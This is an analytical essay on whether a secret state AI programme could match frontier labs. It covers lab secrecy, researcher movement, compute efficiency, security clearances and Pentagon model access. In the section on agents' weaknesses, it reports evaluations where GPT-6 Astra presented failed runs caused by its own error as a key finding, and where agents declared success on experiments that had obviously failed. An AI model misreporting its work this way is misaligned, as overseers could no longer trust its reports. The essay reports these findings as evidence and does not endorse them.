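Labs also keep whole models to themselves for a while. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary that argues for tighter security, describes how leading models spend months inside a company while staff test and refine them. Companies also have a commercial reason to wait, because a model that speeds up their own research would speed up their rivals' research too if they released it. By the time of the article, Google was generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and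 its engineers had an internal assistant, trained on company data, that outsiders could not use.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the government also came from unreleased models. A secret programme can't study such a model unless the company gives it early access, even if it reads everything the company publishes.

### How the secrets get out

Employees who change jobs take many secrets with them. Even if they take no files, they remember which experiments failed. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. In June Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. California, where several of the leading labs have their headquarters, does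 not enforce most contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

These moves spread know-how mostly among the labs. A secret programme can get it by hiring the same people, but they are expensive. According to Akcigit and colleagues, the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned at least $1.9 million a year by 2021, about five times the equivalent figure for universities.

Many good researchers will apparently put up with secrecy if the rest of the job is attractive enough. Zeki thinks DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing may have weakened its appeal, and one former engineer told Nolan that most of the old-timers had joined to be part of a research lab. But current and former staff also blamed departures on low morale, rivals' cash offers and the lure of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic guards its training methods too, and in 2025 it hired 22 researchers and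 engineers for every one who left.

Products also reveal methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI published charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and with more time to think. It did not explain the training in detail, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Even so, rivals learned that the approach worked and roughly what to investigate.

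In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several difficult tests. It published the weights and a paper explaining its method. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

OpenAI had kept the ideas to itself for longer than those four months. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an internal project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. If the link is right, the method stayed out of the open literature for at least 14 months, with the product on sale for only the last four. That is still much shorter than the Defense Science Board's 1970 guess of five years for tightly controlled information. However, a secret that came out is a biased example, because nobody outside a lab can say how long it has kept the secrets that are still inside.

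DeepSeek also showed that a model's abilities can spread through text alone. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, then trained six smaller models on them, all based on other companies' open models. The smaller models became much better at reasoning. A lab that shows its model's full reasoning therefore gives its competitors training material.

Open-weight models also keep a secret programme fairly close to the frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), uploads to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, have tripled since 2023, and GitHub hosts 5.6 million AI projects, though only a tiny fraction of these uploads and projects can be near the frontier.

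A programme that relies on open weights is more than three months behind the labs, because the labs don't release their models at once. If a lab uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after that, the programme gets a model that good seven months after the lab's engineers did. The programme can also learn little from weights alone about how to make the next model, although DeepSeek and Moonshot have published reports on their methods too.

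Finally, secrets can be stolen. According to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. A state programme may get similar information about foreign labs from its country's spies, an advantage no university has. It can't properly spy on companies at home, so it has to ask them for information or pay for it.

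### When everyone stops publishing

The earlier example of ten teams searching 100 possible approaches can show what a secret team loses as other teams stop publishing. In the second row of the table, five of the other nine teams have become closed companies, which, like the secret team, read the open literature without adding to it.

| Teams that still publish | Average months until the secret team has the answer | Average months until the publishing teams have it |
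|---|---|---|
| Nine | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Four | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| None | 50.5 | (no publishing teams left) |

The secret team's wait doubles when the first five teams stop publishing, and more than quadruples when the last four stop. So a secret programme would suffer badly if the few companies that still explain their methods stopped doing so.

Closing also slows the companies that do it. In the second row, they find the answer after 11.5 months, the same as the secret team. They beat the teams that still publish, but they would all have had the answer after about six months if they had kept sharing. Companies in a race may care more about beating each other than about finishing early, so each could decide to close even though this slows them all. In the last row, every company is as slow as the secret programme.

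Real labs don't reach the last row, because ideas still spread between them through staff, products and open weights. But the example supports both sides of the argument about AI secrecy. A government has less reason than it did in 2020 to fear that its secret programme will fall far behind the frontier labs, because those labs have given up part of the advantage that openness gave them. But it also has more reason to fear that the programme will move slowly, because there is less published research to read.

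### What a closed company still has

A company that publishes nothing is still much less isolated than a classified programme. Its employees can quit and join a rival, bringing general know-how even if they respect every trade secret. Each lab loses knowledge this way and gains it from the others. People who leave a classified programme can take their skills with them, but they can go to prison for revealing what they learned there. A programme can hire from the labs, but it can't exchange knowledge with them on equal terms.

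A company also keeps its users when it stops publishing, so it still gets the feedback that a classified programme largely lacks. Academics can test its models through a public interface and publish what they find, which gives the company free criticism from outside experts.

Internal secrecy is also usually looser in a company than in a secret programme. Amodei described need-to-know rules for particular training improvements, and OpenAI's tent covered a particular project. A manager who needs another engineer's help can bring them into the tent the same afternoon, without waiting for a background investigation. A company can also drop a rule that slows the work too much, whereas the head of a secret programme can't waive the law on classified information.

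These differences would shrink if the labs adopted government-style security. AI Frontiers recommends that the government help companies adopt protections comparable to those for nuclear weapons, and suggests that some key staff might need security clearances. It acknowledges that the strictest measures, such as isolated networks, could slow development and put off researchers used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

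## Can computing power, or AI that does research, make up for isolation?

A government whose secret programme has fallen behind could try to buy its way out of trouble. If the programme can't get the newest methods, it might run older ones on far more chips. Researchers describe this trade with effective compute, *E*, which is the amount of computation, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, *A*:

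*E* = *C* × *A*

If a company's methods are twice as efficient as the programme's, the programme can draw level by using twice as much computation.

### What it costs to be behind

How much a lag matters depends on how quickly methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the test scores of 179 models. They put all the models on one scale of ability, then looked at three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight models. Models within a generation differ in size but were trained the same way, so their scores show how much ability rises with extra computation alone. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year.

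A programme whose methods are six months old would then need about 2.4 times (the square root of 6) as much computation as its rivals to match them. The table gives the multiple for longer lags and other rates of improvement.

| Age of the programme's methods | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3 |
| One year | 3 | 6 | 9 |
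| Two years | 9 | 36 | 81 |

The threefold column is close to the 2.8-fold growth in an older study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho and colleagues get ninefold growth when they follow the most efficient models at each date rather than the most capable ones. Their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, so the true rate could lie well outside the table. At fiftyfold, making up for a two-year lag would take 2,500 times the computation.

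A rich state could probably afford to make up for a six-month lag under any of the three columns' estimates. Making up for a two-year lag looks hopeless unless the threefold estimate is right, and even then it would be very expensive.

The table's figures also depend on the lag staying the same length. If isolation slows the programme's own research, the programme will need a growing multiple of its rivals' computation to match them. For example, if outsiders' methods improve sixfold a year and the programme's improve fourfold, a programme that started level would need 1.5 times its rivals' computation after one year and 7.6 times after five.

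The sixfold figure may already be out of date. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before post-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures don't separate better methods from more computation, and improvement on broader measures of ability has not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). But if better methods explain much of the change, a project six months behind now needs more than 2.4 times as much computing power to make up the difference.

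### Why the labs still want chips

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

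These two statements fit together because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. *C* and *A* appear independent in the formula, but computation used for research this year raises efficiency next year. This helps the case for the rich state, because a programme with plenty of chips could use them to search for better methods itself and catch up, instead of relying on less efficient ones forever. It would still need good ideas to test, and isolation cuts off one source of them.

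Kaplan's claim is Anthropic's account of its own work. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures. Labs normally keep these numbers secret, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that releasing them hurt Anthropic competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Methods that more chips can't replace

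The formula has a worse problem, which is that it treats every new method as a discount on something the old methods could do anyway. Reasoning models show what can go wrong. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3, OpenAI's later reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149 on Anthropic's index of ability, as Radar Digital reports. GPT-4o had about the same pretraining loss as o3 and scored only 127. Much of that 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. (Anthropic tested the models under varying settings, so a difference of a few points may mean nothing.)

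A secret programme in 2024 that knew how to build GPT-4o but had never heard of training models to reason would probably have spent its money on a bigger GPT-4o. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o3 scores 2.51, and multiplying computation by about 2.7 adds 0.168. By that arithmetic, the programme would have needed roughly 80 times the computation to match o3, or anywhere from 40 to 500 times depending on which generation of Llama is used to convert computation into score. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 only 11 months apart, and at sixfold a year the table's figure for that gap would be about five times.

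Better methods don't account for all of the 80-fold gain, because o3's reinforcement learning also used extra computation. Another estimate puts the gain from the whole switch to reasoning at about tenfold. On either estimate, a steady yearly rate averages over long quiet periods and a few jumps, so a programme that misses a jump falls behind by far more than that rate suggests.

Adding computing power can't give a model some of the abilities it lacks. For example, a model that has learned only from text still can't examine a satellite photograph.

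### Gains that appear only at large scale

Efficiency also depends on the size of the model. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods help small and large models equally, because they did not have enough data to test this. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it is probably wrong.

The older study estimated that language-model methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of that period. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding other people's estimates for improvements they had not tested.

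Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models grow. The larger one is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small tests, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to do equally well. It needed about 77 times as much at 2017 scale and about 350 times as much at 2023 scale. The other change is a better rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training text, which made training about 3.7 times as efficient in 2023.

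The figure of 350 is a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the comparison had 29 million weights, fewer than even the speedrun's toy model, and a slightly different trend line would change the result a lot. Their reconstruction also accounts for only 3,360 of the 22,000, and it stops in 2023. But *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In its tests, improvements that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every size.

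This puts a small secret team at a disadvantage. It could test an idea as important as the Transformer on its few chips, see a modest gain or none, and drop it. A company with a hundred times the computing power might recognize the idea's value, but might never publish it. The small team also benefits less from methods developed elsewhere, because many of them give their full benefit only in models too large for it to train.

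A team with eight chips can still find smaller improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that one popular optimizer's advantage over an older one stayed about the same as models grew, so the team could develop an optimizer like Muon.

A large programme with old methods has a different problem. If it had missed the Transformer, the penalty would have grown with its computing power, from 8 times to 350 times. Buying more chips would still have improved its models, but they would have fallen further behind what the same chips could have produced with the Transformer.

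Over short periods this matters much less. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company had kept its computation at the 2025 level, they would have been 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is noticeable, but far smaller than the one between 8 and 350. The table's figures are therefore a reasonable guide for a programme that is a year behind, but a poor one if it has missed a major advance.

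### Could a government build enough?

Governments do not currently have more AI computing than companies. El Capitan, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore uses for classified work on nuclear weapons, has about 44,500 chips, each roughly as fast at AI calculations as an Nvidia H100. By 2025 xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at one site in Memphis, and companies have added more since.

A secret programme with all of El Capitan and methods one year behind xAI's would have less than a quarter as many chips as xAI, and its methods would be a sixth as efficient. Its effective compute would therefore be about one twenty-seventh of xAI's. It would need 1.2 million chips to match xAI.

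The programme would also have to keep up as its rivals used more computation. Computing budgets for training notable models have grown about fourfold a year, according to a figure cited by Gundlach and colleagues. A programme that needs six times its rivals' computation therefore needs more today than those rivals can expect to use a year from now.

A single training run is much more feasible. At 40 percent of its chips' top speed, El Capitan could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over two months, enough to train most of this year's Claude models, though the laboratory would have to stop using it for warhead simulations. The research behind the run would take much longer. Final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. If a government programme needed the same proportion of experiments, it would occupy El Capitan for almost two years. This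 rough estimate suggests that a government could copy a known training method with a machine it already owns, but would struggle to discover the next one.

A programme that has to hide its existence faces a tighter limit on computing power. A site with 1.2 million chips would draw one or two gigawatts, about as much as one or two large nuclear reactors produce. Its power lines and cooling equipment would show up in satellite photographs, and few suppliers can fill an order for that many chips without somebody noticing. Spreading the chips over smaller sites works for separate experiments, but the chips in one big training run have to exchange results constantly, and distance slows the exchange. The problem is less serious for a programme that only hides its work. El Capitan, for example, does classified work but appears on public lists of the world's fastest computers.

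The limit may also be loosening. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong worried that if frontier models need fewer than 10²⁶ operations, computing sites too small to monitor may soon be big enough, or already are. The argument concerned international agreements, but it applies equally to a state that wants to hide a programme. One reply pointed out that the figure covers most of the Claude models, but not necessarily the strongest.

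### AI agents as colleagues

Chips can also run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. A programme that can't talk to outside researchers could perhaps use a few thousand of these agents as researchers instead.

Agents have already done impressive work with very few people. In September Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof ran to about 15,000 pages. Its agents took 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments that human readers had missed or left uncorrected.

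Machine-checked proofs suit a secret programme well. A proof checker is a program that verifies every logical step, and it works equally well on an isolated network. Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove, but nobody outside has to referee the argument. A secret cryptography group could already use proof checkers. An AI group would benefit less, because there are few theorems for predicting whether a new training method will work.

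Agents could also help isolated researchers find combinations of ideas they would otherwise miss. An agent is trained on much of the open literature in every field, and a researcher on an isolated network can give it a secret problem that outside experts aren't allowed to hear about. This makes it somewhat like the gatekeepers Quist could not find in classified fields, except that its training data doesn't include work published after a cutoff date.

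Earlier this year, *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, put the speedup from agents in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. This was one person's estimate, and models have improved since. It also describes engineers who had plenty of human colleagues, so it doesn't show what happens when agents replace those colleagues.

### What the agents get wrong

The best evidence on that comes from Epoch AI, which gave models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have sent every piece of their work back for revision if a human had submitted it.

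The agents were good at suggesting research directions but weaker at turning them into experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. A colleague would probably have asked about the blank answers, but a secret programme with few people and many agents might have nobody to do so.

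Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

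That last habit is probably the most damaging for an isolated programme, which mostly needs critics, because a critic that favors its own side's work is a poor substitute for an outsider. Copies of one model also tend to miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses one serious error in five, two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would both miss only one in 25, but two identical copies would still miss one in five. Real copies vary somewhat from one attempt to the next, so their rate would fall between the two. A programme could do better by mixing models from different companies, and the Pentagon's agreements with eight of them might allow that.

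Similar hunches also hinder a search. In the earlier example, ten isolated teams that all tried 100 approaches in the same order were no faster than one team. Agents can avoid repeating each other's tests by sharing results instantly, but adding more agents won't help if none of them would think of the right approach. Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw something similar when they had six agents try to produce four machine learning papers from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and the agents kept falling back on the standard choices in their training data, even when told to do something else. The agents also declared success when the experiments had obviously failed.

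Those agents used models that are now old, so their weaknesses may not last. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in Epoch's November tests, while its predecessor had scored 65 percent a month earlier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research, and report that this progress is becoming harder to measure. A plan for a secret programme that assumes agents will keep their November 2026 weaknesses will probably be wrong within a year or so.

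If agents get good enough, isolation might stop mattering much. Better methods would produce better agents, which would find still better methods. Whether this progress speeds up or slows down depends on a ratio that Davidson calls *r*, the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates even without new chips. A secret programme that reached this point first could pull ahead of open research without reading another paper, but one that reached it six months late could be far behind its rivals. Nobody outside the companies can say whether *r* is above 1, and Davidson asks the companies to publish data that would help settle it.

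### Getting the model first

A programme needs a good model to run agents. If it could train one itself, it would already have solved most of its problem. Otherwise it has to download an open model or get one from a company, which may withhold its newest model for months. In October the best open-weight model did about as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

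Researchers work more slowly with an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The trial was small and tested only one task, and programming is where models are strongest. Still, a programme that had only the older model would start with older methods and improve them at little more than half the speed.

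## What do clearances, isolated networks and need-to-know rules cost an AI team?

A secret programme with plenty of chips and a good model still has to run its experiments under security rules. Suppose a defense contractor hires a machine learning researcher to test whether a newly published optimizer would improve a language model trained on classified reports. At a company without such rules, the researcher could probably start a similar test in the first week.

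### Clearing the researcher

A contractor's employee currently waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance, according to ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances. Starting the case takes 20 days, investigating the applicant's background takes 97, and deciding eligibility takes 126. The government-wide figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) are lower, partly because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

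| | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 243 | 197 | All |
| Whole government, April to June 2026 (projected) | 146 | 82 | Fastest 90 percent |
| Government target | 75 | 40 | |

(The government-wide rows also include some sensitive jobs that don't need a clearance.)

Intelligence agencies take even longer to clear people. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* says the whole process takes 9 to 12 months on average, and that an existing clearance may not speed it up.

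It is hard to tell whether the waits are getting shorter. GAO found that first Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, but background investigations have sped up a lot since the summer of 2025. The data are also unreliable. GAO cites a 2023 review that found several intelligence organizations had not accurately recorded how long their clearances took.

About 80 percent of workers going through vetting can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). But only about half of agencies supplied data, and the figure includes many jobs that involve no secrets, such as some at the Department of Agriculture. New hires who start early may not be able to see classified material.

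Waiting for a clearance is mostly a one-time delay. Within the Pentagon, transferring a worker's existing clearance to a new job takes about two days. A programme that hires steadily will also have some recruits finishing the process every month, so the wait delays the programme's start and slows its growth, but doesn't slow every experiment.

The wait does more damage if recruits give up or fall behind. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have avoided government work because of the vetting. Recruits can keep up with the field while they wait if they stay in another research job, but not if they sit idle. If methods improve sixfold a year, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they improve about 3.3-fold during a 243-day wait. At the older estimate of 2.8-fold a year, they roughly double.

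### Researchers who can't get a clearance

Only American citizens qualify for a clearance. However, a foreigner may get limited access to information no higher than Secret for one particular project, and loses it when the project ends, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* from DCSA, the agency that does most background investigations.

This rule affects AI more than most fields. The EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Concentration*, a secondary summary, reports that 37 percent of top-tier AI researchers in the United States were born there, 38 percent in China and 25 percent elsewhere. The data seem to be from about 2022. Studies like this often lack birthplace data and use the country of a researcher's first degree instead, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls a rough proxy.

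Many of these researchers have probably become citizens. *Voices of Innovation*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that 87 percent of the leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad were still at American institutions in September 2022. If a third of the foreign-born researchers are now citizens, 58 percent of the country's top researchers could apply for a clearance, and the share rises to 79 percent if two thirds are.

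Citizens with close relatives abroad can still have trouble getting a clearance, because investigators look for conflicting allegiances and the risk of blackmail. So a secret programme would probably have to do without at least a fifth of the country's best AI researchers, and perhaps nearly half.

A government could change these rules in an emergency. Many of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists, including Fermi, were born abroad, as was Klaus Fuchs, who spied on the project.

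### Getting the experiment onto the network

Once the researcher has a clearance, the software needs approval too. An official has to sign an authorization to operate, or ATO, accepting the security risk of running the system on a government network. The Pentagon does not seem to publish how long this takes. AI software complicates the process because a typical training program uses dozens of free libraries that change often, and a new version may need another review.

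Then somebody has to copy the code and the model's weights onto the isolated network. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. Getting permission and scanning the files will probably take much longer than copying them.

The delay depends on how often the team needs something from outside. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, and importing new code takes another five. If every experiment needs new code, the work takes 50 percent longer. If only one in ten does, it takes 5 percent longer. A programme therefore loses much more time when it is trying to keep up with other people's latest ideas than when it is developing its own.

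Next, the researcher needs processor time. Companies have queues for chips too, but one that runs short can rent more from almost anyone, while a secret program can only use chips at approved sites. Commercial cloud companies can provide some of these sites, and the Pentagon plans to set standards for new secure data centers.

A researcher who wants to ask a colleague in another compartment why an experiment worked has to meet them in a secure room, and the colleague needs permission to hear about the project. That permission can take a long time even for someone with a clearance. The government now monitors cleared workers with automated record checks, and contractors complained at a recent meeting that an unresolved alert can keep someone from joining a new project, with no date given for resolving it (ClearanceJobs).

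### How long new models take to arrive

In a January 9 memo, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, required that the newest commercial models be available to its staff within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". The memo lists software approvals, contracting, hiring and data sharing among the obstacles, and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any rule not required by law.

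At the time, Anthropic was the only major AI company whose models were available on classified networks, through other contractors, according to the Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, which cites Reuters. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told staff to remove its products.

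On May 1 the Pentagon announced the agreements with eight other companies. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers two kinds of network, Impact Level 6 for secret data and Impact Level 7 for the most highly classified systems. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) noted that some of the companies had not finished their contracts and that the Pentagon gave no date for when the models would be available.

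By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Anthropic's models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that users of Maven, a military intelligence system, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so his account is not neutral. In late August a federal judge had called the Pentagon's actions against the company "illegal and baseless", but a second case was still open.

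None of these announcements says which version of a model reached a classified network on which day, so outsiders can't calculate the delay or check whether the Pentagon meets its 30-day deadline. The dates are better for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for unclassified work:

- In December 2025 the Pentagon launched the service with Google's Gemini, and said that ChatGPT and other models would follow soon.
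- In February OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT.
- In June OpenAI expected to launch in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*.
- On August 31 ChatGPT and Grok finally arrived, as Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported.

ChatGPT took more than six months to go from agreement to launch. Classification can't explain the delay, because the network holds no classified information, though the service does handle sensitive data. Part of the time went on security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). A new supplier's first launch is also probably slower than later updates, which the 30-day deadline mainly concerns.

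Michael said in September that Maven, a classified system, had moved off Anthropic's models "months ago", so it probably had replacements before ordinary staff could open ChatGPT on the unclassified service. If so, urgency mattered more than the level of secrecy. The Pentagon was in a hurry to remove a supplier from a system it uses in military operations, while helping staff with routine work such as travel forms was less urgent.

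A model that reaches government systems may also be less useful than the commercial version. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems, but this is one anonymous person's impression of office work. The official blamed the difference on features missing from GenAI.mil, such as the ability to build agents or connect the service to an inbox. The Pentagon had said in May that staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there, so the official may have meant a more powerful kind. This is another complaint about an unclassified service.

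### Training on secrets

Using a finished model is easier than training one on secret data. Under the plan reported in March, a company would put a copy of its model in an approved data center and combine it with classified data, which the Pentagon would still own. Company staff with clearances would see the data only in rare cases. The Pentagon wants to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images (The Decoder summarizes the plan, which *MIT Technology Review* first reported).

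This arrangement protects the data but makes the research harder. When training goes wrong, an engineer usually looks at the examples the model got wrong. Here, the engineers who know the model best mostly couldn't see those examples, and the officers who could would know little about how the model works. The Pentagon could solve this by clearing more engineers, if it is willing to wait for their clearances.

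Need-to-know rules are a problem here too. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared by the whole department could reveal information to staff without the right clearance (Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*). The Pentagon does not seem to have said whether any of this training has started.

### Should the government lock down the frontier labs?

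Some people want to impose these rules on AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in June 2024 in the essay series Situational Awareness. It proposes that frontier labs use isolated data centers guarded like military bases, require all researchers to have clearances and work in secure rooms, and require several people's approval before anyone runs code. Aschenbrenner thinks only the government could organize this.

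The argument depends on how much the labs' methods are worth. Aschenbrenner estimated that secret methods could give American labs an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. The estimate assumes that methods improve about threefold a year, so a lab two years ahead has roughly a tenfold advantage, and one four years ahead a hundredfold. In 2024 thousands of people at the labs could see the most important secrets, and researchers talked about them at parties. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and points out that trading firms protect secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

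Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research and illustrates the slowdown with a figure of 10 percent, which no measurement supports. He argues that no company will volunteer to slow down alone, because it might lose to its competitors. But the country would be better off if every company did, because keeping 90 percent of the progress is better than having a rival steal all of it.

Whether the trade is worth it depends on two other numbers. Suppose that American labs with loose security make 100 units of progress a year, and a rival working alone would make 60. If the rival can steal everything, the Americans have no lead. If tight security stops all the theft and costs 10 percent of their speed, they make 90 units and lead by 30. But suppose that loose security would let the rival close only a quarter of the gap. The rival then reaches 70, and the lead is 30 with or without the extra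 security. In general, tight security increases the lead only if

slowdown < share of the gap that leaks × size of the gap

Security is worth a slowdown of less than 40 percent in the first case and less than 10 percent in the second. The 10 percent limit would be lower if some spies got through anyway, as they did at Los Alamos.

The better a rival is at inventing things for itself, the weaker Aschenbrenner's argument becomes. OpenAI's Mark Chen, who had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, accepted that DeepSeek had independently found some of the ideas behind o1, so at least part of the gap seems to have closed without theft. Chinese models have generally stayed within months of the American frontier, but theft and good research would both produce that result.

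For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces soldiers. They concluded that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

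The labs quite plausibly leak. There are public cases, including a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Jokes and anonymous interviews are weak evidence of how much has leaked, and people who work in security may be quick to suspect spying. The interviews also can't show how much the leaks helped China.

Harris and Harris want the government to start building secure data centers early, because the work takes years and security is hard to add later. They discuss a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI. But Harris and Harris warn that such a project could fail, and that securing it would be expensive and disruptive.

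One former OpenAI researcher is quoted as guessing that the company neglects security because stricter rules would make it fall behind. This supports Aschenbrenner's point that no company will act alone. It also suggests that some people inside the labs expect more than a trivial slowdown from security.

The main objection to a state-run project is that it would lose talent and speed. Nobody has tested this on a frontier lab, but the figures on clearances and foreign-born researchers support it. Harris and Harris themselves say that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American labs are Chinese nationals. They see this as a security risk, but it also means that a project restricted to cleared citizens would lose many of the people who know how to do the work. At 243 days per clearance, even eligible researchers would wait eight months, unless the government sped up the process or let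 them keep working in the meantime.

The Pentagon's own strategy also gives critics some support. In its January memo, the Pentagon attributes America's commercial lead in AI to competition between small teams whose results everyone can compare, and it prefers this to central planning. Merging the companies into a single national project would give up much of that competition, so it would probably slow research more than a lockdown that kept them separate.

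### Costs that would remain without secrecy

A secret state programme is slow partly because it is run by the government, not only because it is secret. The table shows roughly which burdens an unclassified government programme would avoid.

| Cost | Would it remain without secrecy? |
|---|---|
| Months of waiting for a clearance | Mostly no, though government workers still need simpler background checks |
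| Losing researchers who are not citizens | Partly, because many federal jobs require citizenship |
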